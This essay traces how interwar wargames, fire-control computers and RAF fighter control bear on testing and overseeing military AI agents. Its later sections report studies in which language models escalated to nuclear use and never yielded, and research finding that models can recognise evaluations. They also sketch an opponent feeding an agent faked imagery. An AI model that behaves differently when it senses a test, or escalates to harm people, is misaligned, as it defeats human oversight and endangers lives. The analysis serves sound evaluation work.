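People can draw different lessons from the same exercise, as they did with the British army's Experimental Mechanised Force. In 1927 the army brought together tanks, armoured cars, lorry-borne machine-gunners, motorised artillery and engineers on Salisbury Plain. The vehicles moved at different speeds and had few radios, but the force could still outrun larger bodies of infantry and cavalry, and it impressed many visitors. The American secretary of war, Dwight Davis, went home and ordered an American version. Kuo, by contrast, stresses that the force missed its objectives.

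The army broke up the force after the 1928 season. Its exercises had at least used real vehicles against opponents who fought back, and it had contained the mix of arms that British armoured divisions later lost. In 1931 an all-tank brigade gave a much neater display, manoeuvring by radio through fog in front of the army's leaders. This was a real achievement in control, but the tanks faced no opponent. The display gave tank officers confidence, though it couldn't have exposed the weakness of all-tank formations.

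German officers had the opposite problem, because for most of the period they exercised with dummies. Guderian taught tank tactics before he first saw the inside of a tank, in Sweden in 1929. Dummy tanks don't break down or sink into mud, so these exercises gave no warning of the breakdowns on the march into Austria in 1938. But officers could still practise the skills that turned out to be more important, such as getting infantry and guns to the right place in time for the tanks and passing orders quickly.

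The German army wasn't always open to bad news or new ideas either. According to Guderian's memoirs, his chief in 1929, Otto von Stülpnagel, forbade even theoretical exercises with tank units larger than a regiment. Guderian liked to portray the people around him as fools, so his account may not be entirely fair.

### Japan before Midway

The most famous dishonest wargame is the Japanese navy's rehearsal of its plan to capture Midway, held on the battleship *Yamato* in early May 1942. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, Isoroku Yamamoto, ran the game and acted as chief umpire, although the plan belonged to his own headquarters. Masatake Okumiya, a junior umpire, later described what happened. American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers and scored nine hits on a roll of the dice, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the nine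 hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. He then let the *Kaga* rejoin the game for the next operation.

In June dive-bombers from American carriers sank both ships and two more carriers. Peter Perla, an American wargame designer, defends part of the ruling in *The Art of Wargaming*, although people often tell the story as a simple case of cheating. Nine hits by land-based bombers on moving ships was unlikely, and in the actual battle aircraft from Midway didn't hit a single carrier. An umpire who overrules such an unlikely throw of the dice may be making the game more realistic. Bringing back the *Kaga* is harder to defend, although Ugaki could have argued that he needed the ship to game the next operation. Okumiya also wrote his account after the war, in a book with Mitsuo Fuchida, whose memory later historians have found unreliable on other points.

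In the Midway wargame, Ugaki asked what the carriers would do if an American carrier force appeared while their aircraft were attacking the island, and got a vague answer. Yamamoto then told the carrier commander, Chuichi Nagumo, to keep half his aircraft armed for use against ships. Nagumo did so at the start of 4 June, but he ordered this reserve to rearm for a second attack on the island shortly before he learned that American ships were nearby. The staff had found the danger and a remedy, but had never made anyone practise the remedy against an opponent who was trying to surprise them.

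Some Japanese officers did take their games seriously. Daniels writes in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* that Yamamoto changed his strategy just before the war partly because he lacked confidence in what Japanese wargames had found. But a letter Yamamoto sent to the navy minister in January 1941 suggests that he wanted to attack Pearl Harbor instead of following the traditional plan partly because he believed the games' results. He complained that Japan had never won a convincing victory in games of the traditional plan, and that the staff usually stopped play when the fleet seemed about to be worn down.

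### Did the games cause the change?

Friedman's strongest evidence is that the games changed the minds of officers who had no stake in aviation. Reeves had shown no special interest in aircraft before he came to Newport. The games also prepared men such as Raymond Spruance, who wasn't an aviator, to command carriers at Midway.

The second example, a game from 1933, is more ambiguous. The American plan for war with Japan had been to sail the fleet straight to the Philippines. The American side won the game, but most of its battleships had underwater damage and no dry dock within reach, whereas the Japanese could go home for repairs. An account of the game went to the navy's senior admiral, and the navy moved to a plan for crossing the Pacific in steps, seizing bases on the way. But cautious planners had been attacking the old plan for years. In the Hoover Institution discussion, Friedman recalls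 an army officer saying of the game that the navy had been kidding itself. The game may have settled an existing argument.

There are plenty of rival explanations for the carriers too. Moffett's bureau wanted as many aircraft at sea as possible, regardless of what the students at Newport found in their games. According to a survey in Military Strategy Magazine, earlier historians emphasised shipbuilding and better aircraft, while later ones stressed the hard and uncertain fighting of 1942 or the way the whole system fitted together. Japan gamed less openly than the United States but still put six large carriers into one force before the United States did.

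The college's influence also depended heavily on who led the navy. William Pratt, a former president of the college, asked for its opinion and used it after he became the navy's senior admiral in 1930. After he retired in 1933, the college moved into the navy's education system and lost most of its influence. Its findings hadn't changed, but the navy's leaders no longer relied on them, and the building programme of 1939–40 favoured battleships.

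Even Nimitz's famous remark that nothing in the Pacific War was a surprise except the kamikaze attacks should be treated with caution. Jon Scott Logel, a professor at the college, called it a myth in the Hoover Institution discussion and explained that the familiar wording took shape in letters between the college and the retired admiral. The games also missed other things, including the quality of Japanese torpedoes and the submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping.

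Honest games seem to have helped undecided officers see a problem and given reformers better arguments, but they weren't enough on their own to change a force. They led to change in the US Navy because one man who had played them could redesign a ship's routine and another could decide what to build.

### Testing staffs of AI agents

*Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff*, by Jensen and Strohmeyer, published in July 2025, reports the best-known recent test of how AI agents might change a headquarters. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran the test, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for it. Strohmeyer had run a series of experiments for that office and by then worked on "agentic warfare" at Scale AI, which sells AI to the military. The team used Scale AI's platform, Donovan.

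They compared three designs. In the Networked Staff, each staff section keeps its job and gets its own agent, which is roughly what Posen's theory predicts bureaucracies will do. In the Relational Staff, several groups of agents each produce a complete plan, and one officer or a very small group chooses among them. In the Adaptive Staff, a small human staff works with a planning agent, and other agents keep revising the plans as reports arrive.

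The test used language models and officer workshops, not a working staff. The team gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history and doctrine. They then asked the models to work out each design, list its strengths and weaknesses, and judge how it would do against a Chinese blockade, missile campaign or landing. About ten experienced officers discussed the answers at each of three workshops in winter 2024. The models also gave each design 90 scores.

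| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile campaign | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| All scenarios, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer's summary ranks the Adaptive Staff first across all models and scenarios, and Jensen's later article for American University also presents it as the best. However, their figures show that the Relational Staff did best in the landing scenario. The figures also contain an error somewhere. The Adaptive Staff's three scenario averages give an overall score of 4.23, not the published 4.39, while the same calculation for the other two designs matches the published totals exactly. The Adaptive Staff leads overall with either score.

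The bigger problem is that the scores measure the models' preferences, which may be wrong. The differences were statistically significant, but asking the same three models many times only shows that those preferences are stable. The models also graded descriptions they had helped to write, and they often assumed that communications would keep working. They didn't score the existing kind of staff, so no scored comparison supports the summary's claim that small staffs with agents consistently produced more workable options faster than larger traditional ones.

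Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative". Their main recommendation is sensible: a long series of wargames in which different staff designs face the same threats, with some of the evaluation done outside the Pentagon. Their own study is better understood as a way of choosing what to test first.

### Officers playing with AI

The US Army War College has used language models in events where people were playing to win. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two of these events, both held in July 2025 using Donovan.

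In the first, officers on a staff course played a game set in the Pacific. Because of earlier experience, the instructors initially discouraged the team from using AI. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked the model for a plan. The plan looked fine but ignored resource limits, which the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

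In the second, army strategists had to advise on a response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor the model mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about situations without precedent. One omission by GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old, is too little evidence for that, especially when every student in the room missed the same thing. The event does show that an agent can overlook the same thing as its users, and its agreement then makes a plan look better checked than it is.

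Both stories are useful warnings, but Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence anecdotal. They don't say how many people took part or how often teams without AI made similar mistakes. That comparison matters because any staff can become attached to its first plan.

The Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025 produced more favourable evidence in a more controlled setting, with software and human teams working on the same kinds of battle-management problem. For the third round, the Air Force reported that the best software produced workable plans 97 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for the human teams, who took up to 19 minutes. This is a better test than asking a model to imagine a staff, but it compares the best program with human teams in general, on tidy problems that the organisers chose and marked.

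### Games between models

Researchers have also let the models play by themselves. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries over a series of turns. All five models they tested escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. That year Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between America and China to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to models simulating such teams. The experts and the models made similar choices overall, but the models' simulated discussions were far too harmonious. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

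Those models are long obsolete. Jensen and other researchers followed up in 2025 by testing newer models on a benchmark of 400 foreign-policy questions. Some models recommended force much more readily than others, and the models often gave more cautious advice to China and Russia than to America and Britain.

The most striking successor so far is a study by Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London. In early 2026 he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. The models bluffed, tried to predict the other side's beliefs and took account of their own weaknesses. In nearly every game at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, and no model ever chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

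Payne's opponents adapted to each other, unlike those in the benchmark. The deadline effect is the most useful result for anyone writing rules, because if one change in the set-up can turn a cautious player into a reckless one, a result from a single version of a game is weak evidence of what the model would do in a real headquarters. A model may also recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, though not as well as people could. A model that has read histories of Midway may do well in a game about the battle because it knows where the carriers were, and one that knows a nuclear war is imaginary may use the weapons more readily.

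These games are good for finding possible failures and for comparing versions of a model under the same conditions. They can't show how often a failure would happen in war.

### What the interwar practices would fix

Newport and the Fleet Problems had partial answers to most of these weaknesses.

| Weakness of games with AI | Interwar practice | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model may recognise the scenario | Newport used a wide variety of problems | Change the map, the forces and the deadline between runs, and compare the results |
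| The designers decide what counts as a good plan | Newport revised its rules from measurements at sea | Have officers carry out a sample of plans in the field, then adjust the scoring |
| No real enemy adapts | Students played both sides | Give a human opponent time to study the agent and permission to deceive it |
| The network always works | Fleet Problems used real ships and crews | Run the agent in a field headquarters with jamming and missing reports |
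| The sponsor judges the result | Laning and Reeves came to carriers without a career in aviation | Use umpires who don't work for the buyer or the supplier |

The last of these is the hardest to arrange, as Ugaki's game shows. Hegseth has threatened the funding of exercises that don't use AI, which makes it harder still, because an exercise director now has a good reason to include an agent and no particular reason to let it fail in front of visitors.

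If this explanation holds, armed forces that watch their agents lose to clever opponents will write detailed rules, because their officers will know which tasks went wrong and under what conditions. Forces that see only demonstrations will write general rules, such as a requirement for human approval, because they won't have seen where approval matters. It would count against the explanation if a service that had tested its agents in demanding wargames for several years ended up with the same general rules as one that hadn't.

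In a demonstration, a bridge falls, and an AI agent switches the attack to an upstream crossing and sends out new orders within minutes. An opponent who has watched that twice will leave the bridge standing, feed the agent a faked picture of the wreckage, and wait at the upstream crossing. A staff that has lost a wargame that way will probably require a second, independent report before the agent may move any troops.

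## Machines that advised commanders before 1940

Interwar staffs also had to decide how far to rely on advice from machines. Warships carried computers that calculated where gunners should aim. Bombers carried a sight that could steer the aircraft. By 1938 the RAF was building a network that turned radar echoes into directions for fighter pilots. All of these systems produced answers quickly for people who had little time to check them, though none wrote plans.

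### Aiming a battleship's guns

A battleship's shell could take half a minute or more to reach an enemy ship, and both ships kept moving in the meantime. To deal with this, the US Navy tested the rangekeeper in 1916, a mechanical computer by Hannibal Ford, who had left the Sperry Gyroscope Company to start his own firm (Mindell, 1996, *Datum for its Own Annihilation*).

The rangekeeper split each ship's motion into a part along the line between the two ships and a part across it. The parts along the line gave the rate at which the range was changing. The parts across it showed how far to one side the gunners had to aim. The machine then worked out the range at the moment the shell would land:

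advance range = present range + rate of change × (time of flight + delay before firing)

Suppose the enemy is 18,000 yards away and the ships are closing at 25 knots, or about 840 yards a minute. If the shell takes 30 seconds to arrive and the crew needs 15 seconds to set the guns and fire, the range will shrink by about 630 yards in those 45 seconds, so the gunners should set their guns for about 17,370 yards.

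The gyrocompass supplied the ship's own course. No instrument could measure the enemy's course and speed directly, so an officer guessed them and entered the guess with a hand crank. The machine then calculated where the enemy should be if the guess was right and showed the position on its dials. Men at the rangefinder and the telescopes reported where the enemy actually was. If the predicted and observed positions drifted apart, the operator adjusted the guess until they agreed. If they drifted apart again later, the enemy had probably turned. Once the guess was good, the machine could keep predicting the enemy's position even when smoke hid the ship.

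This let the operator catch a bad input without understanding the gears. If the guess about the enemy's speed was wrong, the gap between forecast and observation grew, and anyone watching the dials could see it. But the method assumed that the enemy would hold a steady course long enough for the operator to correct the guess.

People could overrule the machine at several points. Ford's design let the attendant reject incoming data, or work the whole device by hand if the electrics failed. Spotters watched the splashes and telephoned corrections, and the turrets had their own rangefinders. An officer pressed the firing key, although from 1929 a gyroscope could delay the shot until the deck was level.

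The navy's tests were less severe than they sound. In August 1916 a board of gunnery lieutenants on the battleship *Texas* tried the machine on the problem Ford had used in his proposal, in which two ships passed in opposite directions at 30 knots each. The lieutenants were the kind of officers who would operate the machine, and they reported that its value depended a good deal on the operator's skill. In a later trial on the *Louisiana*, it was no more accurate than a British rival designed by Arthur Pollen. Any good man could run Pollen's, but the ship's officers thought nobody should touch Ford's without an officer present. Mindell thinks Ford's machine appealed to the navy partly because the navy fully controlled its supplier. The Pentagon wanted roughly the same relationship with Anthropic.

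The navy stationed an inspector, usually a gunnery officer, at each manufacturer's works. It also sent gunnery officers and machinists to Ford's factory, where they solved problems on the machines, toured the assembly rooms and learned to adjust the mechanism. According to Clymer's *The Mechanical Analog Computers of Hannibal Ford and William Newell*, some senior officers still preferred the old plotting boards because the boards showed the whole situation at a glance.

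By the early 1930s the new Mark 8 received most of its data automatically but kept hand inputs as a backup. The Mark 37 anti-aircraft system of 1939 also took over the operator's job of correcting the estimate of the target's motion. It tended to oscillate when disturbed, and it broke down completely when engineers added radar in 1941. Operators had probably been ignoring nonsensical jumps in the data, and the designers had to find another way to do that. They seem to have managed it, since the navy eventually bought more than 800 and judged the computer a great success.

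### The bombsight that steered the aircraft

The navy also paid for the Norden bombsight. Carl Norden, a Dutch engineer, delivered the main version in 1931. The next year he began work on an autopilot to go with it, which took him about six years. The Army Air Corps bought the sight for its long-range bombers and made the combination famous.

A bombardier needed to make small course changes in the last minute before release, and the pilot often sat some distance away. In some early army bombers, the bombardier signalled turns by pulling strings tied to the pilot's jacket. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bombing as a Technical Problem* explains that passing minor corrections over the intercom was very difficult in training and worse in combat. The autopilot removed the need to pass corrections to the pilot.

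On the bombing run the pilot gave up steering but still controlled speed and height. The bombardier entered the altitude and airspeed, found the target through the bombsight's telescope, and turned two knobs until the crosshairs stayed on it. The sight used those adjustments to work out the aircraft's drift and ground speed. The autopilot turned the aircraft to follow the sight. The bombardier chose the target, but the sight released the bombs automatically when the angle was right. If the autopilot failed, the pilot could steer by a needle that the sight controlled.

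The Norden bombsight's reputation came from tests. In 1940 Theodore Barth, the president of Norden's company, said that a 15-foot square was not a very difficult target from 30,000 feet. *Daylight Precision Bombing* (Correll, 2008) compares such claims with what crews achieved, and the navy's early tests provide a starting point for that comparison.

| Conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Navy tests, 1931, from 4,000 feet | Half the bombs within 35 feet |
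| Ordinary Air Corps practice, 1940, from 15,000 feet | Average miss of 400 feet |
| US Eighth Air Force, 1943 | Average miss of 1,200 feet; 16 per cent of bombs within 1,000 feet |
| US Eighth Air Force, whole war, from about 21,000 feet | 31.8 per cent of bombs within 1,000 feet |

The two figures for 1943 don't fit together, though Correll treats them as the same finding. If misses had scattered in the usual bell-curve pattern, an average miss of 1,200 feet would have put about 40 per cent of the bombs within 1,000 feet. Perhaps one figure measures the centre of each formation's pattern and the other measures single bombs. The whole-war figure is higher than the Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate of one-fifth, presumably because the two counts cover different raids.

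Height explains part of the decline, since errors grow with altitude. The miss was about 0.9 per cent of altitude in the 1931 tests, 2.7 per cent in ordinary practice and, if crews in 1943 flew at the wartime average height, 5.7 per cent in combat. The comparison is rough because the sources measure misses in different ways, but it suggests that misses relative to altitude tripled between the tests and ordinary practice, and only about doubled again in combat.

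Much of the bombsight's inaccuracy came from bad inputs. Correll repeats an example from the historian Stephen McFarland in which a B-17 at 23,000 feet drops a bomb that falls for 38 seconds. If the sight has the aircraft's speed wrong by two miles an hour, or about three feet a second, the bomb lands more than 110 feet from where it should, even if the calculation is perfect. Bombardiers usually practiced in good weather on a huge painted bull's-eye, while crews over Germany faced anti-aircraft fire and often cloud. Over Japan, the jet stream carried bombers across the target faster than the sight could allow for.

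In 1941 the Air Corps's planners used practice records rather than advertised accuracy to estimate that one heavy bomber at 20,000 feet had a 1.2 per cent chance of hitting a 100-foot square. They planned to send about 220 bombers for a 90 per cent chance of destroying it.

Training helped up to a point. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bombing as a Manpower Problem* reports that before moving on, a student had to drop about 100 practice bombs from 12,000 feet with an average miss of no more than 230 feet. The service trained more than 45,000 bombardiers during the war. *The Bombsight War* argues that the rival Sperry sight was much simpler to learn and at least as accurate in inexperienced hands, which may have mattered more in a mass air force than an expert's best result.

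In 1943 Colonel Curtis LeMay, who commanded a bomb group in England, put his best bombardiers in the leading aircraft and had everyone else release when the leader did. Accuracy improved, though fighter escorts and lower bombing heights also helped. But one man's mistake could now send the whole group's bombs to the wrong place. A headquarters that gave every battalion's planning to the same AI model would run a similar risk.

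### From the radar mast to the cockpit

British fighter control was a network of people, telephones and radar sets. On a summer morning in 1940, a station on the Kent coast might pick up a raid forming over France.

The operator saw an echo on a screen. She could read its distance fairly accurately but its direction much less so, and she estimated the height and number of aircraft. She telephoned these figures to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, Bentley Priory, north-west of London. Scientists at Bawdsey, the radar research station on the Suffolk coast, had earlier tried a device to handle the results automatically, but Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* reports that it was so unreliable that they soon went back to the telephone.

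In the filter room, staff compared her report with those from neighbouring stations. Distances were the reliable part of a report, so staff fixed a raid's position by drawing an arc at the distance each of two stations reported and finding where the arcs crossed. If two stations 30 miles apart on a straight coast reported a raid at 40 and 50 miles, it was 40 miles straight out from the first. The first station alone, with a bearing ten degrees wrong, would have placed it seven miles from there. Staff also had to decide whether three reports meant three raids or one raid seen by three stations.

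The resulting track went next door to the command's operations room, which sorted friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and was then telephoned to the groups and sectors. Each group covered a region of the country, and its controller chose which squadrons to send. Each sector covered part of a group's region from a main airfield, and its controller radioed the pilots a course and height. When the squadron leader saw the enemy, he took over and decided how to attack. The radar masts faced out to sea, so once a raid crossed the coast, the volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked it by eye and ear.

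Filtering had to happen in one place because no single station had enough information to spot a duplicate or correct a bad bearing. Interception, by contrast, left very little time. Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day* puts the flight to central London at 20 to 25 minutes. Even fighters standing ready needed seven minutes to take off and another ten to climb. Bentley Priory could not have steered dozens of squadrons while also watching the whole coast, and a sector controller knew more about his own pilots' fuel and the local weather.

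Central filtering also caused delays. Critics in the Air Ministry argued in 1940 that Fighter Command's groups could filter reports faster, and the RAF moved the work to them after the Battle of Britain. Hugh Dowding, who had built the system, had resisted the change. The best place to filter depended partly on how many skilled filterers there were.

On 6 September 1939, three days into the war, British fighters took off in response to a false alarm, and more reports of raiders came in as they climbed. Some of these "raiders" were almost certainly the fighters themselves. A fault at one radar station seems to have made them appear on the wrong side of the station. Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes and killed one of the pilots. Everyone had followed the procedure, but the system had treated its own response as evidence of a bigger attack. Afterwards the RAF hurried to fit its aircraft with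 sets that identified them on radar.

### The Biggin Hill experiments

The RAF worked out how to steer fighters to bombers before it had a radar chain. Henry Tizard, the chemist who chaired the government's air defence science committee, asked for trials, which began at Biggin Hill airfield in Kent on 5 August 1936. Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* reports that fighters intercepted bombers on 26 of 28 runs in the first series, when the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height. In the second series the bombers could turn at any time, and controllers had to work out a new course after each turn, which caused delays and sometimes complete failure. By April 1937 controllers had brought fighters to within three miles of a bomber in 85 per cent of twenty experiments, even when the bomber changed height, speed and course.

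Early on, someone suggested giving the two navigation officers an automatic calculator that would allow for wind, positions and speeds. They decided that a practised eye, or simple plotting of courses and times, worked better. Tizard then gave controllers a rule they called the "Tizzy angle".

1. Draw a line on the map from the fighter to the bomber.
2. Measure the angle between that line and the bomber's course.
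3. Send the fighter off at the same angle, on the same side of the line.

The two courses and the line between the aircraft make a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft of equal speed reach the point where the courses meet at the same time. If they start 30 miles apart and the angle is 60 degrees, each flies 30 miles, which takes nine minutes at 200 miles an hour. A faster fighter gets there early and can wait. If the bomber turns, the controller draws another line. The rule fails if the bomber is flying away, but then the fighter usually has little chance of catching it.

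The navy needed a computer for similar geometry because gunners cannot redirect a shell after firing it. Simple rules worked at Biggin Hill because a controller could redirect a fighter every few minutes. The answer only had to be accurate to about three miles, since the pilot could then find the target by sight.

The figures need some caution. Seventeen successes in twenty are compatible with a true rate anywhere from a little over 60 to about 95 per cent. There were few bombers, some of them slow Westland Wallace biplanes, and no radar was used up to April 1937. Three miles was close enough by day but not at night, and German bombers met little effective opposition from fighters in the winter of 1940–41. The RAF's night fighters couldn't do much until they had radar on board and more precise radar on the ground.

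An official account that Campbell quotes also praises the trials' "freedom from undue guidance from higher authority", which let squadron and sector officers solve the problems themselves. It says pilots gained confidence because controllers always knew their rough position and could guide them home in bad weather. Dowding, however, complained in December 1937 that he had learned of a new programme by chance. Campbell's father, Sholto Douglas, arranged the trials and later replaced Dowding, so she is not a neutral judge of that quarrel, but the account of the trials does not depend on it.

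Scientists and users kept working together at Bawdsey. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) describes how a small team there in 1938 had aircraft fly test routes, filtered the radar reports, and compared the resulting tracks with the true ones to measure each station's errors. The team found that RAF operators who had watched the screens for two or three hours a day over six months read them better than the scientists did. Another team sat in the group operations rooms and watched controllers use the information. The scientists were so useful during the 1939 exercises that Dowding asked for a permanent section at his headquarters.

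### What the British system depended on

The American political scientist Jon Lindsay makes the Battle of Britain one of his main cases in *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020). He argues that an information system performs well when the organisation's way of working suits the problem it faces. Settled procedures help when the problem is stable, but when it keeps changing they can cut the organisation off from events outside, and units do better if they are free to adapt their tools.

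Fighter Command faced a stable problem, because raids had to come across the sea towards places it already knew how to defend, and bombers could not hide or stop on the way. Roles had also been settled for years. Britain had set up a London air defence network in 1917, with observers and telephones, and added the Observer Corps in 1925, so radar joined a system that already had a way to use its reports. Fighter Command also benefited because the Germans never worked out how much depended on the sector control rooms and did not keep up their attacks on the radar stations.

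Lindsay's explanation fits what happened next. In 1941 the same command, with more and better aircraft, sent its fighters on sweeps over France. It lost roughly 400 of them in the second half of the year and shot down perhaps a quarter as many Germans. The pilots met the enemy at the edge of their own radar cover, where the Germans could choose when to fight. Limited fuel and the distance from base also put the pilots at a disadvantage, so the information system was only part of the reason for the losses. Still, the losses show that the British system was excellent for one problem but did not make them good at air fighting in general.

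The command had also prepared for parts of the system to fail. It had spare control rooms, including one in a butcher's shop, according to Scenario Plus' *Systems Engineering*, and when a bomb cut the power to much of Kent, several radars went down briefly. Observers could still count aircraft with binoculars, and pilots could still search by eye. These fallbacks worked because people used them every day. Manual methods that are written down but not practiced tend to fail when they are needed.

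### Machines that people could open

Engineers could inspect all these machines. Clymer reports that Ford's company calculated how far each product's answers departed from the exact equations in a set of test cases, then divided the permitted error among the parts. When a rangekeeper was wrong, a trained machinist could find out why. The designs also changed slowly. All but five American battleships still had the 1915 design of rangekeeper in December 1941, so a gunnery officer could spend a career learning its weaknesses. By contrast, the Pentagon now aims to field new AI models within 30 days of release.

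Researchers can see some of what happens inside a large language model, but nobody can trace an AI agent's bad recommendation to a faulty part, as a machinist could with a rangekeeper. A rangekeeper also produced just a few numbers, and the splash of a shell soon showed whether they were right. An agent on the bridge might read reports, rule out options and draft orders. Most of its tasks would have no exact answer to check against, and the first sign of an error could arrive hours later.

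The check on the rangekeeper's inputs can still be copied, because it never required anyone to look inside the machine. Before accepting a plan, a staff could have the agent write down what the next reports should show, such as the river's depth at dawn or the number of vehicles on the hill. An officer would then compare the forecast with the reports as they come in. That would catch an agent using an old figure for the river, as long as somebody measures the river. It would not help with a crossing the agent had already ruled out, because no reports would come in about a plan nobody tried.

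## When an interwar lesson carries over to AI

Using the rangekeeper operator's check on an AI agent assumes that a habit from naval gunnery will still work in a headquarters. That assumption is easy to defend, but other claims about the interwar period need more support. In *Lessons on Defense Strategy from the Interwar Years*, Singer recommends the early twentieth century to American leaders as a better guide than the defence cuts of the 1990s, because disruptive machines and rising rivals arrived together then. National Security Journal warns against the period's belief that advanced technology would decide wars quickly. Mitchell (2026) reports in *The Rain in Spain Falls Harder on Ukraine* that the Baltic Defence College in Estonia devoted its entire 2023 conference to 1919 to 1939.

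People who draw an interwar lesson usually leave part of the argument unstated. In full, it has three premises:

1. The explanation is true of the interwar cases.
2. The cause it names is present in the military use of AI today.
3. Nothing new cancels the effect.

If all three premises hold, the same effect should follow today. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 51 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true for another reason, but the interwar case would not support it.

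### Few cases, mostly famous ones

The US Navy is the best case for the bureaucratic explanation, because aviators had carrier commands reserved for them. It also fits the civil-military explanation, because Congress reserved those commands, and the wargaming explanation, because its officers played wargames at Newport. Since the Navy had every supposed cause of success, its success can't show which of them mattered. To separate them, scholars would need two forces that differed in only one respect. The American and British navies come closest, but they differed in who owned the aircraft, how officers played wargames and how wide an ocean they expected to fight across.

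Adam Grissom's 2006 review of research on military innovation, Griffin's starting point, sorted the field into four schools, which attribute change to politicians working with officers, rivalry between services, rivalry between branches of one service, or culture. Griffin complains that the schools are "conflict-averse" because their members add to one another's accounts instead of testing which is right. Even Kier, who says that culture can cause change by itself, later qualifies the claim. Griffin attributes this reluctance partly to the field's closeness to its subject. Most people writing in it are officers, former officers or academics who work with armed forces, and they want to give useful advice.

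Grissom complained that all four schools concentrate on senior people and neglect change that starts in the field. For example, the German army designed its 88 mm gun to shoot at aircraft, but crews in the Spanish Civil War also fired it at targets on the ground. The army reviewed the gun in 1937 and rejected it for anti-tank use, but in May 1940 gunners near Arras used it to stop British tanks whose armour was too thick for the ordinary German anti-tank gun. Theories about senior people may also miss much of what is happening with AI, because senior officials supplied GenAI.mil but ordinary staff built their own agents on it.

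Scholars also bias the evidence by leaving out failed changes. Grissom's own definition of innovation excludes them, which he acknowledged was a problem. Popular memory is similarly selective. Naval Gazing (2025), a naval history blog, points out that people remember the critics who said battleships were finished but have forgotten those who said the same of all surface ships when anti-ship missiles appeared.

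*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes more failures of this kind. In 1961 the army's research director testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the Nike Zeus missile defence system. A descendant of that system went into service at a single site in 1975 and closed within months. The navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun before cancelling it in 2021. Anyone who compares AI with the aircraft carrier should be able to explain why AI won't fail as the rail gun did. GenAI.mil's wide use is part of the answer, since no rail gun ever reached the fleet, but wide use doesn't show that AI will make a force fight better.

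Judging doctrine by the 1940 campaign is risky too. The original German plan put the main attack through central Belgium, where the best French and British divisions were going. In January 1940 a German officer carrying parts of the plan made a forced landing in Belgium, and the high command then moved the main attack south to the Ardennes. Gamelin assigned his mobile reserve to a rapid advance into the Netherlands. At Gembloux in Belgium, on 14 and 15 May, French infantry and artillery stopped two panzer divisions in the kind of defensive battle their doctrine had prepared them for. With doctrine and tanks unchanged on both sides, a different German plan might have led to a long campaign and a better reputation for the French doctrine of methodical battle.

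Doctrine still contributed to the German victory, because officers at the Meuse acted without waiting for orders. But interwar findings are more secure when someone can trace the cause step by step, as with the exchange between Newport and the *Langley*, than when they rest mainly on who won. Tuck repeats Posen's sensible caution that neither change nor stability in doctrine is good in itself.

### What is different about AI

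Moffett's bureau had a large say in the design of its aircraft, whereas private companies decide what the next AI model can do and when it comes out. This weakens the part of the bureaucratic explanation that depends on control of a machine's design, but not the part about promotion, because the services still choose their own colonels.

Frequent software updates would make some lessons from wargames go out of date quickly. Newport revised its carrier rules over about nine years, and most of its findings stayed useful for several years. If a supplier replaced its model every three months and a large exercise took six months to plan, run and write up, the model would probably have changed once or twice before anyone read the results. Findings about the agent's mistakes would need retesting after each update, but findings about people would last longer, since a staff that accepts one model's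 plans unread will probably do the same with the next.

Some of the software an agent relies on will be much older than the agent. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces several military accidents to choices that contractors made years earlier, with little input from the people who would use the systems. His cases include the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the Patriot missile batteries that hit friendly aircraft in 2003.

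Small Wars Journal's *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), by the retired US Army colonel John Herrman, gives a less serious example from the war against Islamic State. In 2017 some American rockets were landing five to ten metres off target because the fire-control software and the launcher measured height from different baselines. Nobody had complained, and the unit found the fault only when it began assessing the damage after every strike. The scientists at Bawdsey did something similar when they compared radar tracks with the true ones. That lesson carries over well to AI because checking results this way reveals errors whatever their cause.

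### Reading other people's wars

Armed forces can now observe how AI is used in an ongoing war. Interwar forces also had wars to observe, but mostly interpreted them as confirming what they already believed.

Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1935–36 with aircraft, poison gas and motor columns, against an army with almost no aircraft. The victory increased Italian generals' faith in fast motorised war. In March 1937 an Italian motorised force advancing on Guadalajara, in Spain, got stuck on wet roads and lost to Republican infantry, tanks and aircraft. Italy still made fast motorised war its official doctrine the next year.

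In August 1937 Japanese navy bombers flew over China without escorts and lost heavily to Chinese fighters. The Japanese navy then ordered a fighter with enough range to escort them, which became the Zero. The US Air Corps, which had only read about the losses, kept planning unescorted raids.

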